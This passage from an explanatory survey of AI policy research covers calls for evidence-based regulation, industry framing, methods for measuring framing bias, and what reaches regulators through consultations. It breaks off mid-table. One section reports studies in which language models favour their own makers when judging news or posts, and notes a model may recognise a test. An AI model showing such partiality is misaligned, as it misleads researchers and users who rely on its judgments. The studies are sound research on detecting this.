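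Casper and colleagues propose using rules to produce the missing evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process rule. Uncertainty about AI can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, such as duties to register models, report incidents and let outsiders assess risks. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the US one.

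"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" compares recent calls for more evidence with statements from earlier fights over tobacco and climate rules, and some are hard to tell apart. Similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, however, and the paper warns against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one group. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later California enacted SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules, so Newsom's demand for evidence delayed regulation in this case but did not prevent it.

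The best argument for waiting is that early rules can fail or do harm. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a model's score on safety benchmarks, which are standardised tests, does not show how it will behave once people use it. If that is right, a law requiring a passing score would cost companies money and give the public false confidence. Another example is the game-theory result that weak rules for specialists do more harm than good.

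These objections apply most to laws that fix a particular test or threshold, and less to incident reporting, which does not depend on anyone predicting how a model will behave. Casper and colleagues add that process rules are cheap, since they mostly require documents, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most burdensome parts voluntarily. But process rules can fail too. If a law requires a risk assessment and companies base it on poor benchmarks, officials will receive many documents but learn little from them.

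People who want to wait for more evidence before regulating AI should be able to say what evidence would be enough. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, five of whose authors had undisclosed company roles, sets four milestones, including a list of risks and research on how much AI adds to each. Among other criticisms, Casper and colleagues call these milestones "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when researchers had reached them.

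### Safety work as a reason for lighter rules

Companies sometimes cite their own protective technology when they ask for lighter rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines techniques that companies present as improving privacy, fairness or safety but that can also reduce the law's control over those companies.

Some of these techniques help a company avoid existing law. Privacy laws generally cover data about identifiable people, so a company that encrypts its data, or trains a model on artificial data, can argue that the laws no longer apply. Google made a related argument in its 2021 response to the consultation on the AI Act. It wanted the Act to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, and said they would make it difficult to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" or to give authorities direct access to data. The technical point is reasonable, since some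 of these methods are designed so that nobody sees the raw data. But Google presented a legal duty as a threat to privacy, and it would benefit if lawmakers relaxed that duty.

Other safety work can influence laws that do not exist yet. Leading developers have voluntary policies to test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when those abilities reach a certain level. Anthropic has described such tests as providing "strong evidence" of what a model can do. In the company's 2024 response to SB 1047, however, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had also called the field "nascent" and urged governments to help it mature. Yew and Judge see a feedback loop in which the tests are treated as rigorous enough to justify self-regulation but too new for binding law, so governments are urged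 to support more research, which then makes self-regulation look more rigorous.

A company can use safety tests in its voluntary policies and argue that the same tests are too immature for law without contradicting itself. It can revise an internal test in weeks, whereas a legislature may take years to correct a statute. But if the tests are too immature for law, voluntary policies that rely on them should not reassure the public much.

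Yew and Judge show how safety claims can work against oversight, but not how often lawmakers accept those claims. They do not argue that the techniques fail to protect people or that companies are insincere. Google had asked for the AI Act to exempt privacy-enhancing technologies and open-source AI systems. The final text has no explicit exemption for privacy-enhancing technologies. It does exempt open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

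### Regulatory capture as an accusation

By November 2026 Amodei was asking for binding federal rules. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

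That phrase is itself a frame. It implies that the problem is rules that protect powerful companies, that Anthropic's self-interest is the cause, that the company is abusing public fear, and that legislators should reject the plan. Developers that want no new rules would gain if legislators agreed, whether or not the plan would make AI safer.

Birhane and colleagues also use the term "capture", but for almost the opposite complaint. They worry mainly about companies weakening or evading rules, and they want stronger regulation. The word alone therefore doesn't show whether a writer wants more rules or fewer.

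An unenacted proposal is not yet capture as Wei and colleagues define it. Sacks could still be right that the plan would favour Anthropic, since smaller rivals would find the tests and assessments harder to afford. The waiting period fits his argument less well, because it would slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

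## How to detect framing bias

Framing bias is a systematic difference in framing between reports with funder ties and reports without them, after accounting for subject matter and the author's prior views. Prior views matter because a think tank that takes company money and argues that regulation stifles innovation may have argued the same thing for years before it received the money. Researchers cannot establish framing bias from one report, however slanted it looks. They need many reports of both kinds on the same subject, and a way to record frames that does not depend on what the reader already suspects.

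### Choosing the documents and recording who paid

Researchers should decide which documents to include before they read any. For example, they might include every report on general-purpose AI models that 40 named think tanks published between April 2021 and December 2024. A written rule stops them from picking the most slanted examples afterwards. The rule should also keep the subject narrow, because a report on AI in hospitals and a report on chip exports will use different frames regardless of who paid for them.

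Next, someone records the funder ties from annual reports, tax filings, lobbying registers and acknowledgements without reading the reports, because a person who has just read a hostile report might search harder for its sponsor. The record should date each tie and distinguish money for the organisation from money for the particular report. It also needs an "unknown" category. If researchers count every report without a visible sponsor as unfunded, hidden funding can make the funded and unfunded reports look more alike than they are.

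Climate research offers a large-scale example to follow. *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (Farrell, 2015) studied 164 organisations that promoted contrarian views on climate change. American tax records showed which of them had taken money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations between 1993 and 2013. Many of the organisations had other corporate donors, so the group without these ties was not free of company money.

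### Writing a codebook and coding blind

Coders, the people who read the reports, use a codebook that defines each frame and includes rules for borderline cases. For the innovation frame, coders might mark a report if it argues that a rule will delay useful products or drive away investment. They would not mark one that only lists innovation among the law's aims, or that quotes the argument to reject it. The codebook should also cover frames that favour stricter rules, which Birhane and colleagues left out of their count.

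Vague coding instructions produce unreliable results. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated coding tasks from 14 published political science studies. In one task, the three researchers judged whether each text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, coded the same texts again and reached 0.64. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since they had seen the texts before.

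Coders should not know who funded a report. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and randomly attached a party's name, or none, to each. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) reanalysed the data in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* and reported that the Green Party's name made coders 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive about immigration. The far-right Freedom Party's name had the opposite effect, and the names of the two mainstream parties had no effect. Coders seem to have relied on the name when a statement was ambiguous. A company's name on a report about AI rules could influence coders in the same way.

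To blind the coders to who funded each report, someone else removes logos, authors' names, acknowledgements and funding statements, and replaces the names of organisations with labels such as "Company A". This will not always work, because an experienced reader may recognise an institute's style or a statistic it often cites. Researchers can check by asking coders to guess who funded each report. If the guesses are much better than chance, the coding was not really blind.

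### Measuring agreement

At least two coders should read the same reports without discussing them. The share of reports on which they agree is a poor measure of reliability, because two people who guessed would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 reports. Both see the innovation frame in 40, neither sees it in 40, only the first sees it in 10, and only the second sees it in the other 10. They agree on 80 reports, so observed agreement is 0.8. Each coder sees the frame in half of the reports. If they had coded at random at that rate, both would have said yes to a quarter of the reports and no to another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

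When a frame is rare, coders can agree on nearly every report and still have a low kappa, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two coders read 100 reports. Both see the frame in 2, neither sees it in 88, and each sees it in 5 where the other does not. They agree on 90 reports, but each coder says no 93% of the time, so chance agreement is about 0.87 and kappa is only 0.23. Nakamura and colleagues had this problem in four of their studies, where coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts but had a kappa below 0.45.

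Their scores use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of coders. Vallejo Vera and Driggers cite the usual convention that an alpha above 0.8 is satisfactory and one below 0.67 is poor. In the first example above, alpha would also be about 0.6, so the researchers should improve the codebook and test it on new reports before comparing groups. Many political concepts fall short of this standard. Across the 14 studies, alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric. Moral rhetoric, perhaps the concept closest to framing, scored 0.46.

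Two coders who share a political outlook may misread the same passages in the same way, so high agreement between them does not prove that their codes are right. It helps to recruit coders who disagree about AI regulation.

### Comparing funded and unfunded reports

In this invented example, researchers coded 100 reports, 50 from institutes with company funding and 50 from institutes without it. They found the innovation frame in 30 of the funded reports and 20 of the unfunded ones. The odds of the frame are 30 to 20 (1.5) in the funded group and 20 to 30 (0.67) in the unfunded group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference. Company money appears to more than double the odds that a report will use the frame.

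The researchers then divide the institutes by political outlook:

| Outlook of the institute (invented figures) | Funded reports with the frame | Unfunded reports with the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Market-liberal | 28 of 40 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Other | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

Among institutes with the same outlook, funded and unfunded reports use the frame equally often. Market-liberal institutes use it in 70% of their reports and other institutes in 20%, with or without company funding. Funded reports use the frame more often overall because market-liberal institutes wrote 40 of the 50 funded reports but only 20 of the 50 unfunded ones.

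Taken at face value, these figures show that funding did not change the institutes' message, because funded institutes wrote the same things as unfunded institutes with the same outlook. Companies could still have funded selectively, by paying institutes that already used the frame to publish more. Selective funding is not framing bias by the definition above, but it could still influence a rule. To detect it, researchers would have to check which institutes companies funded and how much those institutes published before and after they received the money.

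A real study of this size could not settle the question. The 95% confidence interval for the overall odds ratio runs from about 1 to 5. The combined estimate within the two outlook groups is exactly 1, but its interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.7, so a true odds ratio of 2.25 is still possible. Several reports from one institute also provide less information than the same number from different institutes, because colleagues tend to write alike.

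Controlling for an institute's present outlook can also hide the effect of company funding, because the money may have helped to create that outlook. Researchers should instead measure outlook from what the institute published before it first took company money. A better design is to follow the same institutes over time and compare those that gained a company funder with similar ones that did not. If a change appeared only in the first group, and only after the funding began, it would be much harder to explain by prior views.

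### Comparing words and topics by computer

Coding by hand is slow, so researchers also use software, which can process thousands of reports but usually measures something simpler than a frame. Word comparison scores each word by how strongly it is associated with one of two sets of texts. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) uses US Senate speeches on abortion to explain why simple counts mislead. Raw counts made "the" and "of" look like Republican words because Republicans had said more in total. Using each word's share of a party's total removed that problem, but very common words still dominated the lists. Deleting common words beforehand would also have removed "her", which has political meaning in a debate about abortion.

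The log-odds method compares how often a word appears in funded and unfunded reports. A word's odds in each set are the number of times it appears divided by the number of all other words. The software takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds and divides it by the standard error, which is larger for rare words. If "burden" appears 60 times in 100,000 words of funded reports and 30 times in 100,000 words of unfunded ones, the log-odds ratio is about 0.69, the standard error is about 0.22, and the score is 3.1. In sets of the same size, a word that appears twice in one and once in the other has the same ratio but scores only 0.6. The method also adds a small amount to every count so that a word missing from one set does not have an infinite log-odds ratio.

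topica's *Distinguishing words*, a guide to one program for this method, treats scores beyond 1.96 in either direction as significant at the 95% level. If researchers test 5,000 words, about 250 could pass that threshold by chance. The more serious failure is that the software ignores what an author does with a word. A report that calls the compliance burden excessive and one that calls it exaggerated both add to the count for "burden".

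A topic model identifies themes in a collection of texts without needing them divided into two groups. In the standard versions, the researcher chooses the number of topics. The model finds words that tend to occur in the same documents, and returns a list of words for each topic and an estimate of how much of each document belongs to it. The researcher then names the topics and can test whether funded reports devote more space to some of them than other reports do. In climate research, *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016) concluded that corporate funding influenced the themes that contrarian organisations wrote about.

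Researchers have used topic models on AI policy mainly to compare governments. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes one study that grouped 12 national AI strategies by their priorities and another that compared policies from China, the EU and the US. The paper itself combines BERTopic, a newer kind of topic model, with close reading, which is sensible because texts on the same topic can frame it differently. Mueller's report on the €31 billion cost of the AI Act and the CEPS reply disputing it would probably fall under the same topic, since both are about compliance costs. The results can also change with the number of topics the researcher sets.

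### Matching passages and citations

Passage matching compares two sets of documents and returns pairs of similar passages, with a score for each pair. It can find identical wording in different companies' position papers, or a think tank's sentence in a legislator's amendment. Paraphrase is harder to detect than copied text, which shares long runs of words with its source. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) matches public comments with US federal rules and with agencies' replies. Its software converts each passage into numbers that represent its meaning, finds passages with similar numbers, and has more capable models check the likely pairs.

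At an early stage of this process, the basic comparison of meanings had an F1 score of 0.49, and a model trained for the task had a score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found, and a perfect score is 1. The trained model scored below 0.1 for six agencies with few examples to test on. The full process did better on a 2017 rule about internet access, where the regulator had cited individual comments, and recovered 88% of about 1,200 known matches.

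A match does not show who copied whom, or whether the sentence in both texts came from a third document. Quotations from the law itself also produce many meaningless matches. Looser measures of similarity also leave the source of shared language unclear. Farrell compared 40,785 texts from the climate organisations with news articles from the same years, and found that organisations with ExxonMobil or Koch money wrote more like the newspapers did. This held after he controlled for the type of organisation, its assets and its age. All 164 organisations held contrarian views, so he was comparing broadly like-minded groups. Journalists may have picked up the funded groups' language, or those groups may have been better at writing about whatever was in the news.

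Citation analysis lists the sources each report cites so that researchers can sort them by author, funder or type. It can show whether funded institutes rely on a small set of company-sponsored studies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used a language model to extract citations from comments on US AI policy, with F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.86 against hand-labelled documents. The model scored lower, at 0.70, on identifying authors' affiliations, which is a problem if researchers use affiliation to decide who counts as industry.

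Comparisons of citation patterns also need to control for prior views. Tran and colleagues cite research on US congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5% of the cited scientific papers were cited by both political sides. Two institutes with the same funding could therefore cite almost entirely different literature because of their politics. Citation counts also don't distinguish between studies an author endorses and studies the author attacks.

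### Language models as coders

A researcher can give a language model a report and a codebook written for human coders, and the model returns a code for each frame, usually with a reason or a supporting quotation. This comes closer to measuring frames than counting words does, because a capable model can distinguish arguments an author endorses from those the author rejects.

Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models on texts that the three of them had coded by hand. In the seven studies where human agreement was higher, the humans' alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the humans averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Models and humans also tended to disagree about the same texts, which suggests that the texts or the instructions were unclear. But the human coders had no training or practice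 and could not discuss difficult cases. A trained team would probably have agreed more, and the models might then have looked worse.

The paper recommends validating models in stages. Researchers first code a small random sample by hand and revise the codebook where they disagree. They then try several models on further samples and drop any model that agrees with the humans much less than the humans agree with one another. Researchers read the texts on which the remaining models disagree and revise the codebook again. The models code the whole collection only after further revisions stop helping.

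Some reports will be ambiguous. Researchers can calculate the result twice, once as if none of the ambiguous reports contained the frame and once as if all of them did. In the invented comparison above, suppose the frame is clearly present in 26 of the 50 funded reports and 8 more are ambiguous, while it is clearly present in 17 of the 50 unfunded reports and 6 more are ambiguous. The funded share then lies between 52% and 68%, and the unfunded share between 34% and 46%. These ranges do not overlap, so the funded share is higher however the ambiguous reports are classified.

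The human check needs to include passages in which the model found nothing. *Wording Matters* (2026) used a team of AI agents to apply nine categories of rule to 694 policy documents on generative AI. A researcher checked 342 of the labels and confirmed 331, or 97%. But the check covered only passages that the agents had selected, so it could not show how many they had missed. To find out, the researchers would have had to read many whole documents by hand, which they considered too expensive.

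Missed frames are especially harmful if the model misses more of them in one group than in the other. Suppose half of the reports in each group contain the innovation frame. If the model finds 90% of the cases in plainly written funded reports but only 70% in more academic unfunded ones, it will detect the frame in 45% of funded reports and 35% of unfunded ones, even though the true rates are equal. Researchers should therefore measure the model's errors separately for funded and unfunded reports.

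Agreement among models doesn't replace this check, because models trained on similar data may learn similar habits and make the same mistakes. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and AI judge literary style, three model coders agreed with each other more than human coders did on the more interpretive categories. For comments about an author's voice, kappa was 0.48 among the models and 0.34 among the humans. But the models also reported such comments in cases where at least one of the two human coders had not.

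Blinding also matters when models do the coding. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the Austrian experiment with four models from OpenAI and Meta. The Green Party's name made the models 46 percentage points more likely to code a statement as positive, compared with 22 points for people in the same kind of statistical analysis. In a more cautious analysis, the effect on the models was 14 points. The names of the mainstream parties also affected the models, but not the human coders. These models are now old and newer ones may behave differently, but removing the names takes little effort.

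### When a company's model judges texts about that company

Most of the strongest AI models belong to companies with a direct interest in AI rules. A researcher who uses Claude to code reports about Anthropic for framing bias, or GPT to code reports about OpenAI, is relying on a model built by an interested party.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models favour the companies that made them. It asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models score how favourable the answers were. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. The main measure would be 1 if a company's models were always entirely favourable to that company and entirely unfavourable to the others, and 0 if they showed no preference. It was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI.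 Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear preference. At each of the four companies whose models showed a preference, the newest model showed the least, though it may have been better at recognising a test.

These effects are mostly small, and giving an opinion on a scandal leaves more room for partiality than applying a codebook does. Finke and Casper also found that the scoring models, which were not told who wrote each answer, did not favour answers by their own company's models. This supports blind coding, but the finding concerns a text's author, not its subject. Coders can still tell that a report on Anthropic's lobbying is about Anthropic after the author's name is removed.

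Other studies suggest that the direction of the bias is hard to predict. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to associate their own company and its chief executive with "good". Models told that they were a fictional system called Kingo preferred Kingo's fictional maker. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post and estimated the probability that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post named Anthropic, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when the post named Google.

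Researchers can test their coding for bias toward a company by changing only the company's name in a sample of reports and checking whether the codes change. Finke and Casper recommend using AI models from more than one company, or no models at all, for politically sensitive work. If models from rival companies and human coders all give a report the same code, bias toward one model's maker is an unlikely explanation.

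### Two recent studies of AI policy documents

In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Internet Policy Review, 2026), Oleart and Flores Moleón compared three EU texts by close reading: the 2019 ethics guidelines from an expert group set up by the Commission, the 2024 AI Act and the 2025 Code of Practice. They wanted to know what future each text presents as desirable and who is trusted to bring it about. Their codebook had eight headings, including the desired future, the values that justify intervention, the actors responsible, the risks, and whether AI appears as a problem or a solution. They added codes for patterns they had not expected.

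Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that EU policy has gradually come to treat political questions about AI as technical ones, which suits large technology companies because they have the technical expertise. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines share responsibility among developers, regulators and citizens, treat ethics as a continuing discussion, and include social and environmental well-being. The AI Act gives most duties to the companies that provide or use AI systems. The Code of Practice has model providers write their own safety frameworks, assess their own risks and document the results under the AI Office's supervision.

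The references to articles and commitments let readers check this interpretation, but the study is not a test for framing bias. It reports no measure of agreement between coders, and nobody could have coded such well-known texts blind. The comparison also doesn't separate framing from purpose, since a code that explains how providers can meet their legal duties will discuss providers and documents, whoever drafted it. A second coder might have caught the overstated claim that the Act never acknowledges AI's environmental impact, since Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy consumption.

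Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, took a more automated approach, building a tool that scores AI policy proposals on how much they emphasise five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They developed the scoring criteria with subject experts and checked them using topic models and measures of text similarity. They also had commercial language models score policies, and report that the results varied with the model and the wording of the prompt, and understated differences that their own tool detected.

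The tool could help identify which problem a proposal puts first, which is one part of framing. It does not record who the proposal blames, and it might give high antitrust scores both to a proposal to strengthen antitrust law and to one to weaken it. Neither study compares authors with and without funder ties. Comparing successive drafts of the Code would be a fairer test of the shift that Oleart and Flores Moleón describe than comparing the Code with the 2019 guidelines, because the drafts share a purpose.

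## What reaches regulators through consultations

Almost anyone may answer a consultation, but organisations write most of the replies that deal with the details of a rule. Rossi and Stack (2023) say that regulated companies and other business interests often dominate that kind of participation in US rulemaking. Requests for views on AI can draw more of the public. In 2024 an American agency asked about AI models that anyone can download and modify, and received 326 comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) attributes 241 of them to individuals, 30 to companies, 25 to universities and think tanks, 17 to non-profits and 9 to trade associations. These numbers are a poor guide to influence because officials do not treat all submissions alike.

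### How officials sort and answer submissions

Officials first set aside submissions that they do not need to read one by one. NITRD removed duplicates and irrelevant replies before it published 333 responses on a plan for federal AI research. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act factual summary report*, on a planned consumer law, covers 1,594 responses from a single campaign in a separate section, and its main percentages include only the other 1,733. This stops one campaign from dominating the main percentages, but it also leaves nearly half of the responses out of them.

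Someone then has to summarise what remains, and the summary depends on the categories they choose. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 4,322 submissions on the same law by topic, with a word-for-word quotation to support each label. The model picked up concerns missing from the predefined list of topics, such as censorship by payment companies. An official who used only that list could have overlooked them.

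Courts long considered American agencies' responses to comments when deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, but Levin (2025) notes that about a decade ago the Supreme Court began to describe responding as a procedural duty. The duty favours people who can write a detailed objection, since an agency can answer a thousand identical letters with one paragraph. The duty has exceptions. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains that an interim final rule takes effect at once and the agency takes comments only afterwards. Agencies also have no duty to respond to comments they receive through requests for information.

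Interest groups can also influence a rule before and after the comment period. Yackee (2014), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied off-the-record conversations before an agency proposes anything, when lobbyists can change a draft or keep a subject off the agenda. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 regulations that went through White House review and found that lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the text. The file of public comments would not show either kind of contact.

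### What commenters cite in US consultations on AI

Tran and colleagues measured the evidence that commenters bring to American AI policy. They searched the Federal Register for AI terms and selected dockets that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. A docket is an agency's file on one proposed rule or request for information. They selected 40 dockets from ten agencies, though one of their regression models lists only 26.

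The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, and then removed form letters and files without usable text. This left 2,664 substantive comments.

Commenters cite sources in links, footnotes and reference lists, so the researchers wrote a separate prompt for each style and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extract every citation and the sentence containing it. They labelled 101 comments by hand to check the results. They then used simple rules to sort most of the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Claude Opus 5 looked up the rest, and the researchers confirmed 620 of the 623 answers they checked. Of about 26,500 classified citations, 54% were to websites and 20% to research articles.

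In the researchers' regression model, a comment twice as long as another has about 2.4 times as many citations, so they compared commenters at equal length. The model also accounts for differences between dockets and for organisations that comment repeatedly.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
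| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | – | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |

The differences among the last four groups could be due to chance. The groups also cited different kinds of sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did. Trade associations cited research at about the same rate as businesses, but cited legal sources at 3.3 times the business rate.

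The researchers also counted self-citations, meaning references to work by the commenter's own organisation. Self-citation was common among all types of commenter, although the researchers had expected businesses to do it most because an earlier study of public health consultations had found that pattern. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited themselves at least once, and the top 5% made 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 commenters were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

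When businesses cited their own research papers, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The figure was 48.6% for civil society organisations and 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and preprints are a normal way to publish AI research. Across all commenters, preprints made up 41.9% of research citations, with no reliable difference between groups. Only 15.6% of the research papers that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities. These figures contradict the paper's discussion, which describes businesses as the commenters that most often refer to their own research.

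### Whether the results rule out information capture

Companies' comments contain less research than comments from universities and civil society organisations. Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators by burying them in technical material. The researchers see more risk in the few organisations, of several types, that repeatedly submit their own work.

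The result counts against the simplest version of the theory but leaves several others open. Information capture can work through volume, and comparing comments at equal length removes much of the difference in volume. A company that files 60 pages may still give officials more to check than a charity that files six pages with twice as many citations per page.

Citations also measure only evidence that other people can look up, while companies' main advantage is information that outsiders cannot see. A model provider could change a rule by claiming, without a source, that a proposed safety test would delay every release, and the claim would not add to the company's citation count.

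Trade associations complicate the comparison further, because a company can describe its own experience in its comment and leave the legal argument to an association it funds. The researchers suggest this division of labour, but they model companies and associations as separate kinds of commenter. Legal citations may also carry particular weight with an agency that expects to defend its rule in court.

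The categories record a commenter's type of organisation, not its funding. A professor with a company grant belongs to a university, and a non-profit think tank with corporate donors would probably count as civil society. Some of the evidence credited to these groups could therefore be industry-funded research. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments, including research papers, so a study that a company commissioned and attached to its comment would count only if the comment cited it.

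Citation counts also do not measure persuasion. The study did not examine the purpose of each citation or whether regulators acted on it, and many of the dockets have not led to any regulation. It calls civil society organisations "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of source, but it did not record which policies they supported. A campaign group could cite many kinds of source that all favour the same conclusion. The data also exclude private meetings, and the paper acknowledges that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

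### Whether comments change American rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that only business commenters influenced the final rules. Early research had found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters. In the 2006 study, business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Companies may have influence partly because they submit what agencies find useful. In a survey cited by Tran and colleagues, 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

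Allies may also help a company influence rules. Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially coalitions of varied organisations. This gives a company a reason to recruit small firms and non-profits to its side before it comments.

Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies writing rules with large economic effects made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when the request was substantive.

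An agency may cite a comment without being persuaded by it. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they had rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this because they want a record that will stand up in court. A citation in an agency's published reasoning therefore doesn't show that a company's study influenced the rule. The remaining citations, which did come with a change, don't prove influence either, since the agency may have already planned the change.

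Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, extracted 12,243 proposed duties, such as deadlines and reporting requirements, from 29 EPA rulemakings and tracked what happened to each. The EPA revised 69.0% of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Differences between rulemakings may explain much of this gap, because the association within a single rulemaking was weaker and could have been due to chance. Most revisions were to duties that no commenter had addressed. Opposition did not seem to matter more than support, since the EPA revised 62.3% of duties with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter.

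Comments from organisations did not obviously lead to bigger changes in the EPA's proposals. Among 116 heavily discussed duties that the EPA revised, organisations had sent most of the comments on 57% of those with substantive changes and 87% of those with only editorial ones. This result is tentative, because Fan and Yao inferred who was an organisation from the titles of comments and have not checked those labels. They argue that the inequality arises earlier, because only some groups have the resources to find and contest a duty buried in a 200-page proposal.

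Mass comment campaigns, in which thousands of people send the same or similar letters, have little measurable influence on final rules, according to research that Tran and colleagues cite. Advocacy groups run most of them, but companies use them too. Prasad lists the sponsors of 691 campaigns in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* Environmental groups organised 411 and industry 198. The average comment was 223 words long, which leaves little room for data or a legal argument.

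Judge-Lord cautions in *Policy Influence* that the effect of these campaigns is hard to isolate, because groups may decide whether to campaign based on their expected chance of winning. He also finds that lobbying coalitions do better when they mobilise more members of Congress, who side disproportionately with business-led coalitions. If he is right, public-interest groups are putting much of their effort into a method that works less well than one their opponents use.

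Most of this research concerns binding environmental and financial rules, so it applies only loosely to AI, where agencies have mostly asked for information. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026), the closest study on AI, used topic models to compare submissions on the US AI Action Plan with the plan itself. It found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, while individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives were less prominent. This agrees with IAPP's comparison of the same plan.

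However, the administration had chosen its direction before it read any of the replies. According to NITRD's page, the plan is meant to sustain American dominance in AI and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private-sector innovation. Companies that asked for light regulation were agreeing with a policy the government had already announced. Any earlier influence would not appear in the submissions.

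### Who answers in the EU

The Commission's main consultation before the AI Act, on a white paper that set out options for regulation, ran from February to June 2020. It drew more than 1,200 replies, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI*. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed 505 of them, from companies, non-profits, research institutes and other non-government organisations based in the EU. All types of organisation expressed some concern about AI and supported some form of regulation. Businesses were less worried than the others and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

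Tallberg and colleagues found no severe imbalance between types of respondent, although many were based in Belgium, where lobby groups have offices near the EU institutions. Some earlier studies of EU consultations conclude that the Commission has reduced the bias towards business, while others find that business still dominates when the subject is technical and gets little public attention. AI was technical but also widely discussed, so neither finding clearly applies.

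A later consultation was more lopsided. After the Act became law, the Commission's AI Office asked for views on the legal definition of an AI system and on the banned practices. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) covers the answers from about 380 respondents:

| Type of respondent | Share |
|---|---|
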